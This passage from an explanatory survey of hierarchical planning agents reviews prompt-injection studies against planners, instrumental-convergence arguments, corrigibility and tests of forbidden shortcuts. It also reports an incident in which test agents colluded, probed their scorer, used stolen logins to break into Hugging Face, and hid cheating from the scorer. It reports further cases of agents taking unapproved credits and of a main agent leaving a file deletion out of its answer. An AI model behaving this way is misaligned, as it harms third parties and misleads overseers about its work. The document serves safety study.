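Among the four models whose plans changed at all, GPT-5's changed least under attack and Llama's changed most. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable.

Wang attributes DeepSeek-R1's perfect score to its reasoning before it answers. But its plans also showed no variation in ordinary runs, which is odd for a model that normally words its answers differently each time. A fault in how the software recorded the plans would produce the same result.

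The results for GPT-4o and Llama are more worrying, because the critic approved nearly every altered plan. Two other models judged how well the approved plans served the user's goal. Plans without planted text scored 1.00, GPT-4o's altered plans scored 0.80 and Llama's scored 0.68, so the damage was partial. Wang argues that whatever misleads a planner also misleads a critic built on the same model.

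However, one of the two judges was also Llama 3.3 70B, and its ratings agreed closely with those of the other judge, DeepSeek-V3.1. Llama could apparently recognise its own bad plans when it was used as a judge. Some of the critic's failures to detect them probably came from its instructions or the other material in its input.

### Adding a task or shifting the goal

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the four effects on the same six models. In task injection, planted text adds the attacker's task to the user's. In objective drifting, text scattered over several pages gradually changes the agent's goal, for example from finding a cheap product to finding a particular brand. Another model adapts the planted text to the agent's behaviour during the run. The table compares the success rates with those of a single fixed injection.

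| Model | Task injection, one fixed message | Task injection, adapted over several turns | Objective drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.1 almost always ignored a single injected message and usually resisted the adapted ones too, but its goal drifted in nearly three quarters of the tests. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable to injected tasks than to gradual drift. A model's resistance to an extra task is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to a gradual shift. Claude's results show that a model can resist both attacks, at least from an attacker of this strength. The model that wrote the planted text had only 14 billion parameters, although GPT-5.1 planned the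 attacks.

Repeating the user's request at every turn cut drifting on GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 31%, but it barely reduced task injection, from 21.5% to 20.8%. This is probably because a reminder to prepare the supplier report doesn't conflict with sending someone an extra copy. ReCAP's reminders include the model's latest plan, so they would also repeat any attacker's subgoal that had entered the plan.

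### A planted step in a stored plan

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested what a planner does once an attacker's text is already in its plan in *Context manipulation attacks*. They used Agent-E, a web-browsing agent in which a GPT-4o planner reviews the stored plan after every step and a smaller model operates the browser. They wrote extra steps directly into the plan. A real attacker would need access to wherever the agent stores the plan, such as poorly protected files or a cloud service. But the planner is then in the same situation as after step 3 of the supplier example, with someone else's step in what looks like its own plan.

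The success of this "plan injection" depended on how well the new step fitted the user's task:

| Attacker's aim | Unrelated step | Step on the same topic | Steps that lead from the task to the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false answer to a factual question | 0% | 18.7% | – |
| A chosen answer to a question of opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% | – |
| Leaking private data | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |

The planner never leaked private data for a step unrelated to the task, so it compared its plan with the task in some way. That comparison worked poorly when the step seemed to follow from the task. The supplier's planted requirement would also seem to follow from the task, since it concerns the report that the agent is preparing.

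In a second test with 45 web tasks, the attacker tried to extract the user's name, address and date of birth. Without defences, attacks through web page text and attacks through steps planted in the plan each succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then added a safety warning to the agent's instructions and put markers around all web content to identify it as data. Attacks through web pages then succeeded much less often, but the best plan injections still succeeded 46% of the time. The markers cover only text from web pages, so steps planted in the plan are unmarked.

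The corresponding attack on memory succeeded 63% of the time against Browser-use, an agent without a separate planner, under the same defences. A planner that reviews each step thus seems to offer some protection, although the two agents differ in other ways.

### Changing the plan without touching the goal

A planner also reads descriptions of the agents it can delegate to. Users can add these agents, or workers, from public marketplaces, so a stranger may have written the description. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (September 2026), Yu, Ma and colleagues altered the description of one database worker in a seven-worker system. The worker still functioned normally and the user's goal stayed the same. The attack could take effect even if the planner never used that worker.

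The experiment ran the system on GAIA with DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested eight alterations, each aimed at a different planning habit. The percentages are consistent with a set of 51 tasks, so each task would account for about two percentage points.

| What the altered description encouraged | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original description) | 84.3% | 1.52 million | 902 s |
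| Splitting work too finely | 68.6% | 1.56 million | 1,912 s |
| Putting everything into one subtask | 72.5% | 1.03 million | 638 s |
| Adding needless checks | 56.9% | 3.22 million | 1,769 s |
| Overusing an unsuitable worker | 72.5% | 1.51 million | 862 s |
| Avoiding the web-search worker | 37.3% | 0.19 million | 521 s |
| Demanding excessive effort | 66.7% | 2.04 million | 1,252 s |
| Omitting results that later subtasks need | 72.5% | 1.45 million | 887 s |
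| Acting on unsupported assumptions | 74.5% | 1.29 million | 885 s |

Needless checks more than doubled token use and still lowered the success rate by 27 points, so an attacker can exploit even a planner's caution to make it perform worse.

The worst result came from steering the planner away from the web-search worker, whose participation fell from 60.4% to 3.8%. Token use fell by 87% because the system skipped research it needed. None of these studies tests ending a plan early as a separate attack, and this is the closest equivalent. Putting everything into one subtask had a similar but milder effect. In both cases, someone monitoring only token use would see an improvement.

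The findings do not seem to depend on one model or program. With six planner models, the altered description reduced use of the web-search worker to zero or nearly zero. In OWL, another multi-agent system, the same attack lowered the success rate from 68.6% to 46%.

Yu and colleagues also built a filter that rewrites each description before the planner sees it. The filter keeps only the worker's function, inputs, outputs and limits, and removes planning advice and remarks about other workers. With the filter on, success in the web-search case returned to 84.3%. The filter doesn't need to identify malicious descriptions. That would be difficult because at least 23% of the 32,000 marketplace descriptions the researchers sampled already contained text beyond these four kinds of information.

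### Whether the planner is the more damaging target

These attacks target the planner because one corrupted plan can affect every subgoal below it. In Wang's formal account, text that corrupts one tool call in an n-step plan changes at most 1/n of the plan, whereas text that reaches the planner first can change all of it. The 1/n limit assumes that the plan stays fixed during execution. In an agent like ReCAP, which revises its plan after every result, one poisoned result can change everything after it.

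*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two targets by planting the same attacks at different points in planner–executor systems. The attacker sought either a harmful action, such as an unauthorised payment, or a leak of private data. The GPT system used GPT-5 mini as planner and GPT-5 nano as executor, and the Gemini system used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both.

| Where the text was | Attack | Models | Planner | Executor |
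|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | Harmful action | GPT | 82.0% | 60.6% |
| Incoming message | Harmful action | Gemini | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| Incoming message | Data leak | GPT | 72.7% | 52.9% |
| System prompt | Harmful action | GPT | 84.4% | 70.9% |
| System prompt | Harmful action | Gemini | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| System prompt | Data leak | GPT | 69.5% | 62.1% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that attacks on the planner are more effective than attacks on the executor. Five of these six comparisons support this, but the gap is large only in the GPT system, where the executor was a smaller model than the planner. When the same Gemini model filled both roles, the gap for harmful actions was three points in one case and almost nothing in the other (85.20% against 85.18%). Some of the planner's apparent weakness may therefore come from the difference between the two GPT models.

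The study also planted text in the report that the executor sends back to the planner. It classes this as an attack on the executor, although the planner reads the text. The supplier's invoice reaches the planner through this report. Harmful actions followed in 76.1% of cases with GPT and 77.9% with Gemini, somewhat less often than when the text was in the planner's first message.

These rates record only whether the attacker's one action took place, not how much damage the attack caused or how many other subgoals went wrong. They also apply only once the text has reached an internal message or a system prompt, and an outsider would first have to get it there.

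Dong and colleagues also gave each system the harmful tasks openly, as if the user had asked for them. The systems carried out 85% of them with the GPT models and 83.5% with Gemini. Text planted in the planner's first message had success rates of 82% and 88.6%. An attacker who reached the planner thus had about as much influence as the user, which is further evidence of lost provenance.

### Security amplification

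Sending a second agent to check the first doesn't help if both read the same planted text. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) documents a case in which an agent asked a subagent to fetch Python programming advice from a page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. The subagent returned the advice and deleted the file. A second subagent, sent to verify the result, confirmed that the advice was on the page and followed the same instruction. The main agent accepted both reports, and its answer to the user didn't mention the deletion.

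In 2016, Christiano proposed security amplification, the task of turning an agent into a system that is harder to mislead. He treated this as a separate problem from reliability amplification, which deals with agents that fail at random. He measured security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. The share of bad inputs matters less, because an attacker deliberately searches for them.

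In each round of the process, many copies of an agent would form a more secure system, and a new model would then learn to imitate that system using less compute. If every round made a bad input ten times harder to find, an attack that initially took 1,000 attempts would take a million after three rounds.

For the first part of each round, Christiano suggested meta-execution, a method in which no agent reads the whole input. One copy of the agent might see a single word, while other copies work with descriptions such as "a sentence made of these parts" and question the copies that hold the parts. If a certain phrase makes every copy misbehave, an attacker can no longer exploit it just by writing it in an invoice, because no copy would read the full phrase. The attacker would have to lead the copies into producing the phrase themselves, and the copies can make that difficult by varying their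 wording at random.

A persuasive but wrong argument is harder to make harmless, because somebody has to judge it. The copies could examine its structure by asking whether one statement follows from two others, without reading all three in full. But an argument might remain convincing no matter how abstractly the copies examine it, in which case further rounds would add no security. Christiano could not think of a plausible example of such an argument and was unsure whether it should count as misleading.

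A deeper problem is that small, harmless steps can combine into any computation, so an input could act as a program that the copies carry out without any of them detecting what it does. The attack on the supplier report already works somewhat like this, because each component does something reasonable with the text it receives. Christiano later wrote that the general approach still seemed plausible to him but that meta-execution could not work on its own. He also expected that, even if it worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had made a system more secure.

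Today's subagents divide work to save time and context, and they provide little of this protection. The extracting subagent reads the entire invoice and returns free text, so the attacker has to mislead only that subagent to reach the planner. A design closer to Christiano's idea would let it return only a number for each invoice. The planted requirement could not then enter the plan, although the attacker could still supply a false amount. But under the same restriction, the subagent that searches the mailbox could not have told the planner about the web portals, and the report would have left out two suppliers.

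## Why an agent may adopt subgoals its user would reject

An agent can adopt a subgoal that its user would refuse even when nobody has planted text in anything it reads. Suppose the supplier agent needs two invoices from web portals but has no login for them. It finds an old email in the mailbox, in which a colleague shared her own portal password. Using that password would complete the subgoal "gather the invoices". The user never ruled this out, probably because the possibility never came up.

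### The argument from usefulness

The case for expecting such subgoals has three premises:

1. A planner picks subgoals because they look useful for the goal above them.
2. Some things are useful for a great many goals, including access to systems, money, computing power, and knowledge of how someone will judge the work.
3. The goal, as the agent represents it, does not exclude getting these things in ways the user would object to.

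If all three hold, the planner will tend to pursue these things whatever task the user gave it.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it play more and better chess. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

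The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name instrumental convergence. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and instrumental goals are its subgoals. Bostrom held that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, but that machines with very different final goals would share several instrumental goals: staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

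Language-model agents differ from the machines in these arguments because they learn from text in which people make plans. People who write "gather the invoices" rarely mean "by any means", and later training teaches models to refuse some actions outright. The last premise, that the goal does not exclude what the user would reject, is therefore the most doubtful. Whether it holds depends largely on the information the agent has when it plans, which may be only the words "gather the invoices".

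Whether an extra step pays also depends on how much it helps. Let p₀ be the chance of completing the task without the step, p₁ the chance with it, V the value of completing the task, and c the cost of the step as the agent counts it. A planner that weighs only these quantities takes the step if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c.

The table sets V at 100 and uses invented numbers for the password.

| Situation | Success without the password | Success with it | Expected gain | Cost the agent counts | Does it use the password? |
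|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own login | 95% | 97% | 2 | 5 | No |
| The agent has no login | 10% | 90% | 80 | 5 | Yes |
| The agent has no login but counts the user's objection as a cost of 200 | 10% | 90% | 80 | 205 | No |

The same planner doesn't use the password when its own login works, but does when it has no login. Good behaviour when a task can be done by permitted means is therefore weak evidence of how the planner will behave when it can't.

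### When a subgoal displaces its goal

A subgoal is normally worth pursuing only while it serves the goal above it. People don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone, as Yudkowsky remarks in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). But a subgoal can replace the goal it was meant to serve, a failure that *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls a "subgoal stomp".

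Training can lead an agent to adopt subgoals its user would reject. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded an agent for each successful subagent, it launched subagents the task didn't need.

Delegation can have a similar effect without any fault in the model. Suppose a parent agent starts a subagent with a fresh context and the assignment "get the March invoices from the two supplier portals". The parent needs the invoices for a report, but the subagent has only the assignment. If the invoices then turn up in the mailbox, nothing in the subagent's context shows that the portals are no longer needed, so it may keep trying to get into them.

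### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Bostrom reasons that because resources would be valuable to a wide range of intelligent agents, those agents will probably pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that this doesn't follow. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and would probably fail. Whether an agent pursues something depends on the effort, the risks and the alternatives, as well as on how useful it would be.

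To find out what rationality alone implies, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires we draw at random. Each way the world could turn out, W, gets a number D(W) for how well it satisfies the agent. Before the draw, every outcome has the same expected number, values above and below that average are equally likely, and the number for one outcome reveals nothing about the others. The agent chooses the option A with the highest expected utility,

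EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of outcome W if the agent chooses A.

In a one-off choice between two options with different consequences, an agent with randomly chosen desires is equally likely to prefer either. Each set of desires that favours seizing a data centre, for example, has an equally likely opposite that favours leaving it alone. Rationality alone therefore doesn't make the agent more likely to seize it than to leave it alone.

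Gallow finds three tendencies in more complicated choices. One is that, with three or more options and normally distributed desires, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. The likely range of an option's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ P_A(W)²), where P_A(W) is the probability that option A leads to outcome W. The square root equals 1 for an option with a certain outcome and 0.5 for one with four equally likely outcomes. A wider range makes an option more likely to be either the best or the worst.

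The agent also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if each is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent keeps them two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

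For a similar reason, the agent favours options that lead to more choices later. If it can take one prize now or wait and choose among nine others, it waits nine times in ten. It may favour such options even when they are dangerous. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and if it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

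Gallow concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support the prediction that a superintelligent machine would by default cause a catastrophe. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

Random desires are a poor model of a language-model agent, whose user has just told it what to do. Gallow acknowledges a version of this concern but sets it aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. A specific goal can make extra resources pointless. If an agent's only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire technology would delay the delivery. But a specific goal can also make one resource nearly indispensable, as the missing login is for the supplier report. Gallow's argument therefore counts against the claim that nearly every agent will seek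 power, but it doesn't settle whether an agent will seek access when it is stuck on a task.

### Restraint inside a shared plan

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer a more hopeful argument in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*. Someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake won't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if they melt the oven while fetching the cocoa powder, they can't bake the cake. The subgoal of fetching cocoa therefore has an unstated condition that it shouldn't make the other steps much harder.

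The condition is broader in a restaurant, where several chefs work towards the same long-term success and nobody knows what customers will order tomorrow. A chef baking one cake has reason not to waste ingredients, to put the eggs back where others will look for them, and to keep the others informed. Clean plates and counter space are useful for almost every dish, so a chef who cares about the restaurant has reason to keep them available rather than hoard them, as a chef who cared only about the cake might.

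According to this reply, some resources are useful for many goals, but an agent need not grab them for that reason. If this is right, an agent that treats its task as a subgoal should take care not to obstruct other people's work. Wentworth and Lorell go further and suggest building agents with no final goal, which would avoid interfering with any subgoal that many goals share. They present this as a direction for research and have not yet formally worked out the unstated conditions.

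Even within the plan, the restraint might not survive delegation. Take the subagent that knows only that it must get the March invoices from the two portals:

| What the subagent should do | Could it work this out from its assignment? |
|---|---|
| Save the invoices where other agents can find them | Yes, because someone evidently wants them |
| Avoid locking the accounts by guessing passwords | Yes, because a locked account would block its own work |
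| Leave the emails with portal links in the inbox, because another subagent is still searching it | Only by guessing that others are using the inbox |
| Leave a colleague's password alone | No, because using it makes no other part of the report harder |

Adding a sentence to each assignment that tells the subagent it is part of a larger plan may partly solve the inbox problem. The subagent could then be careful without seeing the rest of the plan, just as the chef in the restaurant example can be careful without knowing tomorrow's orders. Training may work against this, though. Gandhi and colleagues score each subagent on its own assignment, so a subagent that gets its invoices by disrupting another's search does not lower its own score.

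Showing subagents more of the plan should help them coordinate with one another, but it would not solve the password problem, because they couldn't learn from the plan alone what the user would forbid. A subagent that sees the whole plan tree still finds nothing in it that protects the colleague, whose interests are not part of the report. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city.

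A test could give the same subgoal to three groups of subagents: one with only the assignment, one with a note that other agents are working on the same task, and one with the full plan. Researchers could count how often each group damaged other agents' work and how often it crossed a boundary outside the plan. If this analysis is right, more context should reduce the damage much more than the boundary crossings.

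### Correction has to reach every subagent

Users can sometimes correct an agent that has adopted a bad subgoal. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. The paper also requires a corrigible agent to preserve people's ability to correct it even when it creates new subsystems. This matters especially for recursive agents, because any subagents they build must be corrigible too.

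If a command to stop doesn't reach an agent's subagents, the agent could obey it while they carry on. Suppose the user notices a wrong total and tells the supplier agent to stop. The supplier agent stops, but a subagent it had already told to send the report still sends it to the finance team.

Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function (a formal statement of what an agent values) that would make an agent shut down on command without giving it a reason to prevent or provoke the command. The function also had to ensure that the agent's subsystems would shut down. None of the functions they examined met every condition.

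For today's agents, shutdown is partly a software problem, because the program that runs the subagents can end all of them when the parent stops. Other corrections have to be passed along as text. If the user writes "don't use anyone else's password" halfway through the task, the parent has to recognise which subagents this affects and tell them, and they have to do the same for their own subagents. Suppose each of the 39 nodes below the root in the earlier example is a subagent, and each handover independently has a 95% chance of preserving the correction. The chance that it reaches all of them is 0.95³⁹, or about 14%.

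A subagent also needs a rule for whose corrections to accept. It is easy to hijack if it accepts them from anyone, but if it accepts them only from its parent, the user cannot correct it when the parent is the source of the problem.

### Shortcuts in controlled tests

Researchers began testing language models for instrumental goals before many such models worked as agents. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He, Li and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue these goals. The title refers to a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks covering six behaviours: avoiding shutdown, hacking, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people, and pretending to share their aims. Another language model scores each answer.

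In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson ran the benchmark on 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think from successive stages of its training. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify, as in mathematics and coding.

| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
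| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Verified rewards, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Verified rewards, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The final model suggests that reinforcement learning discourages instrumental behaviour, though the researchers would have concluded the opposite had they stopped at step 200. The rate of instrumental behaviour also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% after learning from example answers to 22.4% at the end of training.

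The size of the peak is uncertain. When a second model scored the same answers, it agreed with the first on only 55% of them at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons before answering. If later versions reasoned longer, some low scores may come from responses cut off before the answer. The benchmark also scores text, so a high score shows that a model can write a plan for avoiding shutdown, not that it can carry one out.

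*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents' actions in seven office-like tasks in a simulated computer system, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent had to prevent a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It could scale back the service and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, and a program checked the state of the system to see whether the agent had used it.

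Ten models ran each task three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The rates the researchers report imply the following counts for each condition:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works (baseline) | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
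| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Success described as critical, in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%, but telling the agent that success was critical did not change it. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents used it 17 times if it helped and once if it didn't. This supports the premise that planners choose subgoals because they are useful. The results also fit the inequality above, in which a missing login matters because it lowers the chance of success by any other route.

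Most agents still behaved well when the procedure was blocked. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 instead transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none, so the tendency to take shortcuts depends heavily on the model. The 86 shortcuts include the 18 runs in which the rules permitted the shortcut.

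Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In 69, it had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limit before acting, so ignorance of the rules does not explain most cases. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Either giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck or reminding them of the policy reduced this to four.

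The tasks were short, involved no real users and did not use subagents, so the 5.1% does not estimate how often deployed agents break rules. The tasks in the blocked condition also had a shortcut available, and a blocked agent without one might have stopped instead.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reconstructs how the agents came to do it.

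The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task names a flaw in a program and asks the agent to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the flaw named in the task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. It meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages through shared software.

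The attack makes sense as a chain of subgoals:

| Depth | Subgoal | Why it seemed useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass the assigned task | OpenAI had set it |
| 1 | Get the scorer to accept a flag obtained in another way | Many tasks were impossible by the intended route |
| 2 | Learn how the scorer decides | The agents didn't know what would convince it |
| 3 | Find records of other runs | The records might reveal how scoring worked |
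| 4 | Gain access to Hugging Face | Some of the records might be there, in private datasets |

Each step is a plausible way to achieve the one above it, yet the last has almost nothing to do with what OpenAI asked for. Not all the agents followed the steps in this order, and many only vaguely hoped that Hugging Face would have something helpful.

Every subgoal below the top two levels rested on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They formed this belief after reading the ExploitGym paper, but OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified flaw. According to METR, they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. That would still have been cheating, but they would have had no reason to attack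 anyone to learn about the scorer.

The attack also shows how an agent can get around a goal that does exclude the bad subgoal. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many treated this rule as a fact about the scorer and looked for ways to appear to comply. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' results suggest that clearer rules help, but a rule backed only by the threat of a bad score gives a planner a reason to study the scoring.

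### Who joined, and why

About 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and most of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used other AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

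| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploration without a definite purpose | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Access, knowledge of how the work is judged, and the answers themselves head the list. The first two are among the things that the argument from usefulness predicts. The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another judged the activity malicious and did not take part, but such refusals were rare.

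Delegation spread the subgoals further. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had at some point received work from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. None of these agents had started the others, so a record of which agent launched which would not have shown how the work was passed down.

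The agents showed much of the restraint that Wentworth and Lorell describe, but mainly towards one another. They shared discoveries, asked others to hold off while they used a common resource, and let others veto risky steps. One agent announced a countdown before replacing a shared file that belonged to another agent. Hugging Face was in the position of the taxi driver. One agent avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen login details. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain their consideration for one another better than any reasoning about shared goals.

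Some agents put gathering information ahead of the task it was meant to serve. They volunteered for experiments that could reveal how the scorer worked but would probably make them fail. Others urged one agent to end its run for such an experiment while it still had a very large budget. It hesitated because it would lose its own chance of passing, then agreed, writing "Sacrifice rational." It had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and mistakenly expected the scorer to fail it anyway, so its decision departed less from its goal than it appears.

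OpenAI's own investigation points to the same conditions as the controlled tests. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company found the worst behaviour when agents had a potentially impossible task and a great deal of time and computation. The hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another. The company did not publish the exact prompt, so outsiders cannot judge how much the wording contributed.

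METR's inquiry has important limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. The researchers did not check in detail the labels for the agents' reasons. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any important removals.

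The transcripts also came almost entirely from agents that had found the message board. They show what happened once agents with stuck tasks could pool their work, but not how often an agent working alone would have done the same. The inquiry did not examine how training produced the behaviour either. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Nearly all their attempts at concealment targeted the automated scorer, so they did all this with no apparent aim beyond passing a test.

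## Limiting the depth, number and cost of subgoals

Some agents in the Hugging Face attack had enough budget to run for days on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI could have ended those runs sooner by capping levels of subgoals, subagents or tokens, all of which software can count without reading the plan. Recursive planning needs some such limit because nothing in the method guarantees that it will stop.

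### Why planning may never end

In 1994 Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved that plan existence is undecidable for unrestricted hierarchical task networks, the older planning systems that split tasks using rules written by people. This means that no program can decide, for every set of rules and every task, whether a plan exists.

Their proof uses two tasks that the planner can alternate between. The rules can split each task into many different sequences of actions, which can be any length because a rule may include the task it is splitting. Conditions on the actions force the planner to follow each action from the first task with the matching action from the second, so a plan exists only if both tasks can produce the same sequence. These rules work like context-free grammars, which generate strings of symbols, and mathematicians already knew that no program can decide for every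 pair of such grammars whether they share a string.

A planner that tries every possibility will eventually find a plan if one exists. If none exists, it may search forever, and it cannot always tell whether there is a plan to find.

Erol and colleagues also found restrictions that make the question decidable:

| Restriction on the rules | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| No task can reappear beneath itself | Every branch ends after a limited number of levels |
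| Subtasks always run in a fixed order, without alternating between tasks | The planner can work out separately what each task can achieve from each starting situation |
| Each rule produces at most one task that needs further splitting, and that task comes last | The planner never has to remember unfinished work from higher levels |

A decidable question can still take a very long time to answer, and an agent may never stop even if it knows that a plan exists. For example, a rule might replace "gather the invoices" with "remind the supplier" followed by "gather the invoices". This rule meets the third restriction, but an agent that follows it will send reminders forever if the supplier never replies.

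Language-model agents can stop despite the theorem, because they don't have to decide whether a plan exists. An agent can give up after an hour, and any fixed limit will force it to stop. But an agent that can write and run programs faces problems at least as general as those in the proof, so no monitoring software could always distinguish an agent that needs more time from one with an impossible goal. When a limit ends a run, the user learns only that the agent did not finish.

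The restrictions are also hard to apply to a language model. A developer can search a written set of rules for any task that appears among its own subtasks, but a model generates its subgoals as it works and may label the same task "gather the invoices" at one level and "collect missing billing documents" at the next.

### Depth caps

A depth cap ends every chain of subgoals after a fixed number of levels, but it does little to limit how many subgoals there are. If each goal splits into *b* subgoals down to depth *d*, the number of nodes, including the root, is

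1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1).

| Branching factor | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 781 |
| 20 | 21 | 421 | 8,421 | 168,421 |

A depth-4 tree with a branching factor of 5 has 781 nodes, 625 of them at the lowest level. Lowering the depth cap by one level therefore removes 80% of the nodes. If each node were a subagent using 20,000 tokens, the full tree would use about 15.6 million tokens and the depth-3 tree about 3.1 million.

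The branching factor matters just as much as depth, and a depth cap does not limit it. In a recursive language model, a short loop can start thousands of calls at depth 1. Gandhi and colleagues limited both the recursion depth and the number of steps each agent could take, but their agents wrote code that could launch several subagents at once, so even a few steps could produce a large tree.

In their crafting tests, the cap of 12 levels was mainly a backstop, because the model's training and the structure of the recipes kept the tree of agents small long before the cap would have limited it. Even with only two subagents per agent, 12 levels allow 8,191 agents, whereas the trained model needed an average of 694 steps for a whole hard task.

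### Caps on subagents and the work left over

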